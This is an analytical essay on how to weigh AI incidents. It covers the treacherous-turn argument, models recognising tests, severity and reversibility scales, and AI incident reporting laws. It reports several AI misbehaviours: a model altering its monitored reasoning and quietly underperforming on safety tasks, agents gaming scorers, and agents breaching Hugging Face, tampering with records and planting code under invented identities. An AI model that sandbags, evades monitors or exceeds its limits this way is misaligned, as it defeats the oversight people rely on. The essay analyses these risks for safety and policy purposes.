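A good record could also mislead people because the system has a reason to produce one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first described this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. He imagined a period in which crude AI systems cause accidents through bad judgement and better ones cause fewer, so people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. Eventually they build a system that has harmful goals and is intelligent enough to understand that people will trust it only if it behaves well. It cooperates until it is too powerful for anyone to stop, then acts on its goals.

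Watching such a system in a sandbox wouldn't reveal that it was dangerous, because a safe system and a dangerous one would both behave well there. A clean record would therefore be almost no evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A simple model shows why small failures might not come first. Say the system gains G if it defies people and succeeds, loses L if it fails, and gets nothing extra by continuing to cooperate. If p is its chance of success, defiance pays only when

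p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L/(G + L)

If failure would be nine times as bad for the system as success would be good, it will make an attempt only when its probability of success, p, is above 90 per cent. As its abilities grow and p rises from 10 to 50 and then 80 per cent, observers see no attempts. They see the first one only after p has passed 90 per cent, when it will probably succeed.

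The argument requires a system with a goal that lasts from one task to the next, a fairly accurate estimate of its chances of success, and enough restraint to pass up every poor opportunity. A system that thinks its chances are 95 per cent when they are really 20 will act too early and usually fail, which would give people the warning that Bostrom thought they might not get. Developers also run many copies of a model, and one copy that acts too early could expose the others.

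### Models that recognise tests

A system that behaves well only when watched must be able to tell when it is being watched, and current models can do this to some extent. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. Souly and colleagues found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, apparently more often than the two older models did.

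Awareness of being tested may have made Astra's behaviour look worse in the test, since it sometimes justified an attack by saying that the target was fake. A treacherous turn would instead make behaviour look better during testing. The stated reason may also have been an excuse. Astra dismissed one file fingerprint as synthetic because it was 63 characters long, when it had the correct 64. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

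OpenAI has measured a related ability, how well a model can control the written reasoning that monitors read. When its reasoning ran to around a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed instructions to alter it in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra also produced no written reasoning in some of its successful simulated attacks. OpenAI says the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so. These tests establish the ability but provide little evidence about whether the model would use it unprompted.

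Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Underperforming on a task is very different from seizing power, and it could have an innocent cause, such as training that discourages attacks. But it shows that monitors can miss a model's departures from what people asked of it, so a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than for a model that works openly.

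### The case for gradual warning

People who expect gradual change can reply that the agents of 2026 did nearly the reverse of what Bostrom described. They broke rules to raise test scores, long before they could have won anything by it, and left messages and reasoning that investigators could read. In AISI's ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, which a system waiting for the right moment would be unlikely to do. The only reply it got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it took as approval in 44 per cent of runs.

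This evidence makes it unlikely that these models were all patiently concealing a plan, and it supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that smaller failures come before larger ones. It carries over less well to later models. Investigators can find only the misbehaviour that leaves traces, so the models in detected incidents will always look fairly open. Developers also respond to these incidents by training the behaviour away. If the next model never attacks anyone in a test, we can't tell from that result whether the training removed the tendency or taught the model when to hide it.

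Serious failure could also arrive suddenly without any deception, because a small improvement at each step of a long attack greatly raises the chance of completing it. If an agent needs 32 successful steps in a row, each with the same independent chance of success, a 95 per cent chance per step gives it about a 19 per cent chance of finishing. That is close to GPT-5.5's 2 in 10 on The Last Ones. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of finishing is about 73 per cent. Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy and Astra's complete success may reflect this kind of steady improvement. People who looked only at completed attacks would have had little warning, but they would have had more if they had measured how far each model got.

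Stix and colleagues describe another route, in which society gives highly capable systems so much access that an ordinary malfunction is enough to cause disaster, without any system pursuing a harmful goal. The gradual view therefore holds only if systems don't turn treacherous and their abilities and permissions grow slowly enough for people to see small failures and fix the causes before large ones become possible.

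### Observations that would separate the two views

More months without injuries would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect them for now. Tests that vary what the model can gain, or what it believes about its situation, would be more informative.

| Observation | If danger grows gradually | If systems wait until they can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Testers raise the odds that a forbidden action will work | Clumsy attempts even at poor odds, and more as the odds improve | Almost no attempts at poor odds, then a sharp rise |
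| Testers make a test harder to recognise | About as much misbehaviour as before | More misbehaviour |
| Testers compare a model's best work with its work when a high score would bring restrictions | Similar scores | Lower scores when restrictions are at stake |
| Testers run successive models through the same test | Partial failures before complete ones | Clean results until a severe failure |

The last comparison is the easiest to run, but its results might come too late. The others can reveal a problem while the model is still in testing, although none is conclusive alone. For example, a model may hold back on a hacking task because its training discourages hacking, so testers would have to check whether it also holds back on harmless tasks when a high score would lead to restrictions.

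The second comparison also requires testers to know what the model believes, and its written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to that. Within single runs of AISI's simulation, Astra called the same target real at one point and simulated at another. OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring, which reads signals inside the model. If it works, testers could check whether a model that behaved well had recognised the test without saying so.

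## How severity, scale and reversibility change the weight of an incident

Even if testers knew exactly how often a model would break its limits, they would still have to decide how much each breach matters. An agent that edits a dormant wiki without permission and one that copies itself to a server its operators can't reach have both left their approved scope, but few people would give the two events equal weight. Three properties explain most of the difference. Severity is how bad the harm is for those affected. Scale is how many people, systems or places an event affects. Reversibility is whether people can restore the earlier state, and how much time, money and effort that would take.

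### Harm done and harm that was possible

Severity, scale and reversibility apply both to the harm that occurred and to harm that could have occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, scored one case both ways while testing rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. Security researchers had taken under three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens. The harm done scored 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but an attacker with the same access could have caused harm scoring 4 or 5.

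Scale can also make an incident more serious than any single harm within it. People used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3, while the images together reach 4 or 5.

A single figure for harm done does not show differences in severity, scale and reversibility. Suppose two incidents each cost $1 million. In the first, an agent ruins all the stock in a warehouse, so the damage cannot grow. In the second, an agent plants hostile code that damages one customer's systems before the company removes it. If there was a 1 per cent chance that the code would spread and cost $1 billion, the expected cost when the agent planted it was about $11 million. The two incidents are equal in past harm, but the second is a much worse sign for the future.

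The opposite mistake is to judge incidents by the worst outcome anyone can imagine. Suppose a chatbot gives a user the wrong date for a film, and he causes a fatal crash on the way home from the wasted trip. Almost any failure can lead to a death through a long enough chain of events like this, so worst cases can't separate grave incidents from trivial ones. A more careful approach is to identify what would have had to be different for serious harm to occur, and estimate how often those things are different. At Moltbook, it would have been enough for a criminal to find the security hole first, while the fatal crash depends on several unrelated accidents.

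People use "potential harm" to mean either what an event could have become with worse luck or what the same fault could do elsewhere in the future. The 2025 database deletion was very unlikely to injure anyone, but the same fault in a hospital could injure someone. Two people can therefore disagree about how serious the deletion was because one is judging the event and the other is predicting what the fault could do next.

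### The nuclear event scale

Nuclear regulators have long had to rank harmless events alongside deadly ones. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) in 1990. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes its seven levels, and the designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

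| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Explosion of nuclear waste at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Radiation kills one person |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | A steelworks melts a lost radioactive source, and 50 employees receive small doses |
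| 1 | Anomaly | Someone steals a gauge containing radioactive material, which turns up undamaged days later |
| 0 | Below scale | One of a reactor's four backup generators fails a test |

Officials rate each event against three criteria and keep the highest rating. The first is the effect on people and the environment. The second, which applies only to large facilities, is damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material. The third is the loss of "defence in depth", the practice of putting several safeguards between a fault and an accident.

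The second criterion places Three Mile Island, where part of the core melted but nobody suffered a radiation injury, above an event in which radiation kills somebody. Under the first criterion, too, officials look beyond injuries when a release is large. They measure the radioactive material that escaped, because a well-run evacuation can keep people's doses low even in a severe accident. By the same reasoning, Hugging Face's success in cutting off OpenAI's agents doesn't make the intrusion minor.

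The third criterion covers events with no consequences. The IAEA gives the example of a reactor that relies on four diesel generators if the electricity grid fails. If the grid fails and all four start, the event is Level 0. If staff discover that all four have been out of order for a month, the event would probably be Level 3, even though the grid never failed.

Officials can also raise a rating by one level if several safeguards failed from the same cause, or if procedures or the safety culture were poor. Failing to investigate a warning can count even when the warning was false. In one example, a hospital technician's badge recorded a radiation dose of 54 millisieverts in a month. Investigators concluded that she had never received that dose, but officials still rated the event Level 1, partly because the hospital had done nothing about the reading.

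An event without actual consequences can't be rated above Level 3, and it can reach that level only where a failure of every safeguard could cause an accident of Level 5 or more. This cap keeps imagined accidents from outranking real ones. If each level were exactly ten times as severe as the one below, a Level 3 near miss would be equivalent to a 1 in 100 chance of a Level 5 accident, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of a Level 7. Officials don't calculate ratings this way, since they mostly count the remaining safeguards. But the arithmetic shows that the cap can underrate near misses, because a harmless event that had an even chance of becoming another Chernobyl would still get only Level 3.

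INES excludes malicious acts, an exclusion that would also be hard to apply in a similar scale for AI. An agent that breaks into a company behaves much like a human intruder, although nobody may have wanted the attack.

### The fire at Vandellòs

On 19 October 1989 a mechanical failure started a fire at Vandellòs I, a gas-cooled reactor near Tarragona in Spain. The turbine's vibrations also broke a water pipe, and about 4,000 cubic metres of water flooded the lower floors of the turbine and reactor buildings, according to the Clean Hydrogen Partnership, a European research body that records hydrogen accidents. Firefighters took four hours to bring the fire under control. The plant lost two of the four systems that circulated gas through the reactor and two of its four main heat exchangers. The flood also disabled two systems that remove the heat a reactor keeps producing after it shuts down.

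The next day, the provincial governor said the fire had affected only the electrical part of the station, according to *Fire Under Control in Spanish A-Power Plant*, a Reuters report printed in the Los Angeles Times. That reasonably described where the fire had burned but left out what it had disabled. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, lists the reactor's cooling system among the damaged equipment.

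The fire had no radioactive consequences for the environment, according to *Vandellos I nuclear power plant*, a page by the industry association Foro Nuclear. It still has a Level 3 rating on INES, according to the association's *The third Spanish nuclear power plant*. The rating came later, because INES didn't exist in October 1989. Since there was no radioactive release, the rating must reflect how many safeguards the plant had lost. One failure had damaged equipment in two buildings, which suggests that some safeguards were less independent than they looked.

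The remaining cooling was enough, so people regained control of the reactor and the danger passed within hours. But the damage came to about $100 million, and the plant never ran again because the owner decided that restarting it would cost too much.

### Severity and persistence

Two recent schemes try to rate AI events the way INES rates radiation events. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues place scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity combines how many people an event affects with how badly it affects them, so it includes scale. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm, both by keeping the AI system from doing more and by interrupting any process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through, which leaves the fallen ones down.

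The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the figure used for human extinction. They score costs on a logarithmic scale from 0 ($1) to 100 ($550 trillion) and draw a line at 62, or about $1.4 billion, based on a US government threshold for events of national importance. They call anything below the line a "Deviation", anything above it "Bounded" loss of control, and an irreversible catastrophe for all of humanity "Strict" loss of control. The deleted database is one of their examples of a Deviation.

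The two axes are more useful as ideas than as measurements, because Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph has no place for an event that has cost little so far but that nobody can stop. Measuring severity in dollars also hides differences in harm. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. At that value, a crash that killed one person would score 48 and count as a Deviation, a category meant for limited harm and inconvenience. The Hugging Face intrusion would also be a Deviation, and even the $100 million that Hugging Face requested would score only 54.

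Stix and colleagues accept that cost may not be the best measure. They also say that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events, so a low score gives some information about the harm but not about what might follow it.

### The warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, puts more weight on behaviour. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists seven indicators of lost control: scheming, deception, manipulation, acquiring resources without permission, self-preservation, pursuing a goal other than the intended one, and behaviour that drifts over time. The report's warning levels depend mainly on where the indicators appear and how many appear together.

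| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | None |
| 1, low | Indicators appear only in research and controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several studies find the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in real use |
| 3, high | Incidents in real use form a pattern, two or more indicators occur together, or they become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators occur in one case, systems conceal what they are doing, and measurable harm occurs |
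| 5, emergency | People can't contain the system, corrective measures fail, and harm occurs on a large scale |

Measurable harm first appears at Level 4, so incidents can raise the warning level to Level 3 without hurting anyone. In August 2026, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* put the incidents at Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2. IST reasoned that the behaviour had moved from tests to real systems, and that all the cases shared one indicator, acquiring resources without permission.

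That rating looks low by IST's own February wording. IST found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, which fits Level 3. It found three in AISI's most serious case, in which an agent invented identities to get malicious code into a software project. Three indicators in one case is a sign of Level 4. The lower rating has some support, since the incidents all began in tests and AISI found no resulting harm. The wording is also unclear about how many signs a level requires. But IST published its rating before the outside investigators described the full extent of the OpenAI agents' coordination and their attempts to tamper with records, both of which point towards a higher level.

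The scheme also includes a threshold beyond which people can't return a system to a safe state without destroying something. An incident's harm can therefore already be permanent even when its severity and warning level are both modest.

### What it takes to undo an incident

IST defines loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. People can lose one of these abilities and keep another. Gruetzemacher (2026) presents a framework for incidents in which an AI system already operates outside human control. It separates response, which means containing the system and ending the threat, from resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that the event does less damage. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into containment, restoring control, restoring the technical state and restoring the state of society.

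The Hugging Face intrusion shows how far apart these tasks can be:

| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Containing the attack | Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July |
| Restoring control | OpenAI reported shutting down the models by 23 July, then found and stopped one more version on 29 July |
| Restoring systems | Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, but nobody can recall any private data that outsiders copied while it was public |
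| Undoing social effects | Users had to replace their access tokens and decide whether to keep trusting both companies with their data |

Restoring control took 16 days longer than containing the attack. Someone who looked only at the first row would call the incident short and reversible.

Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the next. A website can restore itself by deleting every sexualised image that Grok produced, but this doesn't restore the reputations of the people in the pictures. A later task can also be easier than an earlier one. A developer whose model weights are stolen can rebuild its servers within days and still have no way to contain the copy.

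Waiting for a repair can also cause harm that the repair doesn't undo. If a hospital restores its records after a week, it has recovered the data but hasn't reversed the effects on patients whom doctors treated without those records.

### The value of waiting

Irreversible harm is worse than the same harm with a remedy, and it also changes when people should act. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible act has a hidden disadvantage if useful information is on its way. Arrow and Fisher's example was developing wild land. A developer who waits can use what they learn in the meantime to decide whether to build, which is no longer possible once the land is developed.

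An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A company is deciding whether to release an AI model now or wait one period while testers study it. The model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. A safe model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. A dangerous model also brings 10 in the first period but does harm worth 60 in the second, unless the company has withdrawn it. By the end of the first period, everyone knows whether the model is dangerous.

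If the company publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them. The expected value of releasing now is

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6

Releasing now is worth 6, which is more than the 0 from never releasing but less than the 8 from waiting. A company that waits gives up the first period's 10 and then releases only a safe model, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the company offers the model as an online service, it can switch a dangerous one off after the first period, so releasing now is worth 10 + 8 = 18.

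| Choice | The company can withdraw the model | The company can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 18 | 6 |
| Wait one period | 8 | 8 |

The model and the chance of danger are the same in both columns. The columns differ only in whether withdrawal is possible, and that difference reverses the best choice.

Waiting helps only if it reveals whether the model is dangerous. Suppose testers detect a dangerous model with probability r and never raise a false alarm. If the company releases any model that passes, waiting is worth 12r − 4, which exceeds 6 only when r is above about 83 per cent. A pause without a good test has a downside and little benefit. The argument for waiting is also weaker if a model can recognise the test and behave well until its release.

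The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected more generally that delay can be irreversible too. A patient who dies while regulators study a medicine gains nothing from its later approval, and money spent on a precaution cannot be recovered. In the example, suppose that defenders would have used the new model to find a flaw in their software, and that without it they suffer a permanent loss of 3 in the first period. Waiting is then worth 5 and releasing now is worth 6, so releasing now is again the better choice.

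Sunstein's objection doesn't defeat the argument, but it does mean that the risk of irreversible harm isn't enough by itself to justify a pause. The decision also depends on comparing the permanent losses from pausing and from continuing, and on what the pause would reveal. This favours pausing after an incident if a repeat would be irreversible and an investigation is likely to find the cause. If a backup can repair the damage, the developer can usually fix the fault and carry on.

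### Four cases compared

Incidents can rank in different orders on severity, scale and reversibility. The table compares three real events with a hypothetical theft of an advanced model's weights.

| Case | Severity | Scale | Reversibility | Plausible worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Elaine Herzberg died | One person and those close to her | None for the death; Uber could take its cars off the road | The car hits a group of people |
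| Hugging Face, 2026 | Exposed data, stolen credentials and costly repairs | One company and some of its customers | Good for machines and keys, poor for copied data | Altered software reaches many users, and nobody can undo all the damage |
| Deleted database, 2025 | Lost data and disruption | One business | Good; the user reported recovering the data | The data are lost for good and the business fails |
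| Stolen weights, hypothetical | Little at first | One developer | None for the copy | Criminals or escaped agents use the model for attacks in many countries |

The Uber crash ranks highest in actual severity because it is the only case in which someone died. The Hugging Face intrusion probably ranks highest in actual scale. The theft has done almost no harm yet, but it may be the hardest to contain.

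Putting the four into one order requires a common unit and a probability for each worse outcome. A simple version is

weight = harm done + probability of the worse outcome × extra harm

The next table is in millions of dollars, with a death valued at $13 million. Nearly all the other figures are assumptions. The extra harm is five more deaths in the Uber case and $10 billion in the Hugging Face case, which is somewhat less than NotPetya cost. The Hugging Face probabilities use the earlier event tree's estimate of a 0.6 to 7.5 per cent chance that altered files reach users, and assume that one in ten releases of altered software would do that much damage.

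| Case | Harm done | Extra harm | Low chance | High chance | Weight at low chance | Weight at high chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car | 13 | 65 | 1% | 10% | 13.7 | 19.5 |
| Hugging Face | 10 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.75% | 16 | 85 |
| Deleted database | 0.1 | 5 | 10% | 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Stolen weights | 1 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 11 | 1,001 |

The fatal Uber crash ranks first if only harm done counts. The Hugging Face intrusion ranks first at the low chances, and the theft ranks first by a wide margin at the high chances. With the low figure for Uber, the theft outweighs the crash if the theft's chance of leading to $100 billion in damage exceeds about 1 in 8,000. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the true chance is above or below that.

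There are several good objections to this result. The most obvious is that the figure in the column for extra harm again depends on imagining a worst case. If losses have a heavy tail, no particular figure is the natural choice, and entering $1 trillion instead of $100 billion makes the theft almost ten times as weighty without any new evidence. A second objection is that open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones on cyber tasks within months. Stolen weights would then mostly give attackers early access to what they could soon download, so only the damage done in those months should count. This second objection is strong for cyberattacks, but it holds only while open models keep catching up.

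Another objection, which Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, is that a single scale for deaths, distress and damage to democracy contains value judgements and tends to favour harms that are easy to count. Someone may reasonably hold that one certain death matters more than a small chance of a large financial loss, whatever the result of multiplying probability by severity. That person would rank the Uber crash first at the low probabilities, and perhaps at the high ones.

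The deleted database comes last in all three orders, but that depends on judging the event rather than the fault behind it. If the same permission were common in hospitals, and one deletion in ten there led to ten deaths, those deaths would add $130 million of harm. Multiplied by the one-in-ten chance, that gives a weight of about $13 million, roughly that of the fatal crash. This example relies on a forecast of where people will use agents, which could be right even though the 2025 deletion was never close to killing anyone.

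## Which events without injury must be reported

The theft of a model's weights could matter more than a fatal accident and still hurt nobody for months. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether a company must tell the government about such an event before anyone gets hurt. The European Union, California and New York have each passed an incident reporting law, and all three mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred.

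### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reproduce the definition in Article 3(49). It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- somebody's death, or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
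- an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An event can therefore qualify without an injury, but only if it causes one of the listed outcomes. Loss of control and theft of model weights are not on the list, so either would count only if it led to an outcome that is, for example if escaped agents permanently disabled a power station.

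Reporting deadlines depend on the type of AI system. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a report within 2 days of a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days of a death and 15 days in other cases. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately been required to report serious incidents without undue delay.

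The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further than the Act itself. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within 5 days, even if nobody is hurt. The Code expressly includes theft of the model's weights, even by the model itself. Loss of control is one of the Code's four main areas of risk, but it has no reporting deadline of its own. Signatories might not have to report an agent that ignored an order to stop but didn't breach anyone's security.

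### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
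2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A cyberattack as costly as NotPetya could therefore qualify without injuring anyone. A developer that loses its weights, or control of its agents, doesn't have to report this under the first or third clause if nobody gets hurt, and only the deception clause requires no harm.

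The deadline shortens to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this does little to speed up reports of stolen weights, because the theft must already count as a critical safety incident. If thieves are preparing an attack with the weights, the first clause doesn't apply until they have injured somebody.

Legislators added the injury condition late, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says reporting is meant to let governments intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe, and the injury condition fits poorly with that purpose. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to several of the law's definitions every year, but "critical safety incident" isn't one of them. Large developers must send the state regular summaries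 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials may learn of a control problem that way.

New York's legislature first passed a broader rule. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists triggers including unauthorised access to a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting without a user's request. The event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, but no harm had to occur.

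The governor then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise replaced much of the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed the original in December 2025, and legislators passed the agreed changes in 2026. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so stolen weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. It therefore covers fewer kinds of event than legislators first intended. Companies will have 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

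### Control incidents

Three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency, or NSA, and the cybersecurity agency CISA) define an incident without mentioning harm. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), issued on 16 October, lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order had told agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

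A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Such actions "may or may not affect an external party".

Control incidents are classified by their source, an AI system, so an event can qualify without causing harm. Cybersecurity incidents are instead classified by their target, a computer system or its information. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment has exceeded its operator's limits even if the bank later reverses the payment. Harm affects only an incident's severity, and the agencies have left severity scores for future work.

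They also define a control near-miss, an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. An agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails would probably qualify. If the agent gets out and does no damage, it has already caused an incident, although many people would call that a near miss.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects that the document excludes agents that attackers have manipulated, and that it is written for laboratories rather than for the organisations their agents break into. His company could profit from such concerns, but his first objection is fair, since the victim suffers the same intrusion whether or not the agent was manipulated, and may be unable to tell who directed it. His figures also support a category that doesn't depend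 on harm. He counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, of which only about half reached an outside party.

The agencies ask companies to meet their legal reporting duties first and then voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. California could also give federal guidance legal force. Under SB 53, the state may accept compliance with a federal guidance document if the document's reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses this route must then follow the document.

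### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether reporting criteria catch the events they are meant to catch. They combined elements of AI law with rules from fields such as finance and public health, and applied eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, with or without harm.
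4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has recognised harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale?
6. Does containment require countries to coordinate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that affects other systems or countries?

The outcome is "escalate" if the event needs international coordination, "alert" if it calls for shared information or support, and "discard" if it needs no international response. The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available, and then varied the details.

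| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI; non-consensual deepfakes; psychological harm from conversations with AI; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; poisoning of model data by several agents |
| Alert | Exposed database on a platform for agents; strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent |
| Discard | Alleged ricin terror plot; military AI targeting; failure to escalate a credible warning about public safety |

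Gomez and colleagues conclude that requiring reports only after harm is confirmed misses events that the developer can see early. For example, a developer may know that somebody has copied its weights but never learn what the thief did with them. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can observe both the danger and the resulting harm.

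They misread SB 53 on one point. They write that stolen weights count if the theft causes death, bodily injury or property damage, and they cite section 1107. That section is part of the Labor Code's whistleblower provisions, and its definition helps determine which employees the law protects. Reporting is governed by a separate definition in the Business and Professions Code, which doesn't mention property damage in its clause on stolen weights. The duty to report stolen weights is therefore narrower than they thought, which strengthens their criticism.

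The test also revealed harms that are not visible in any single event. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such figures against an agreed acceptable level, as banks do with fraud losses, and escalating any abnormal change.

The researchers had to use some judgement in applying their own framework. The deepfakes and the psychological harm met the severity criterion after the researchers grouped the separate cases, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. All ten incidents came from areas where serious harm was plausible, so the test is weak evidence of how many trivial events the criteria would escalate.

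Discarding the ricin plot is the hardest result to accept, since the researchers themselves label it a near miss. Discarding it is reasonable if AI made no real difference, for instance if a chatbot only repeated what any search engine would have found. If a model gave meaningful help, the third criterion requires escalation even though nobody was poisoned. The decision is harder when investigators don't yet know what the model contributed. The question about causation comes first, so uncertainty about it can remove a case before anyone compares it with similar plots or considers it as a near miss. An alert would be safer until the facts are clear, since sharing information about one alleged plot has little downside.

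### The Hugging Face intrusion under each definition

| Rule | Does the intrusion count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Unclear | No injury or failure of critical infrastructure; exposed personal data might infringe fundamental rights |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if it covers the test | A serious cybersecurity breach counts without injury |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | No injury and no known loss near $1 billion; the deception clause is arguable |
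| RAISE Act, original version | Probably | Controls failed and agents acted on their own |
| RAISE Act, amended | Probably not | Same definition as California's, and not in force until 2027 |
| US control incident | Yes, but reporting is voluntary | Agents took significant uninstructed actions beyond their limits |
| Gomez and colleagues' framework | Escalate, or at least alert | Escalate if OpenAI lost control; otherwise the near-miss criterion fits |

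It is uncertain what must be reported under European law, partly because the AI Act excludes research and testing on models before they go on the market. Most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, but the rest ran on one that was already public.

In California, the dispute would be about deception. Many agents showed an interest in tampering with records of their own actions. The exception for tests of deception may not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. But the agents said they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI, which would make the first judgement as the developer, could deny that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A large developer that fails to report an incident when required faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

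### Why a legislature might wait for an injury

Companies need to know when they are breaking the law, and a death is easier to recognise than a loss of control. The AI Act's clause on fundamental rights is an example of a vaguer test that is hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer must first identify every relevant duty, decide what would infringe each one and find signs of this in its own data.

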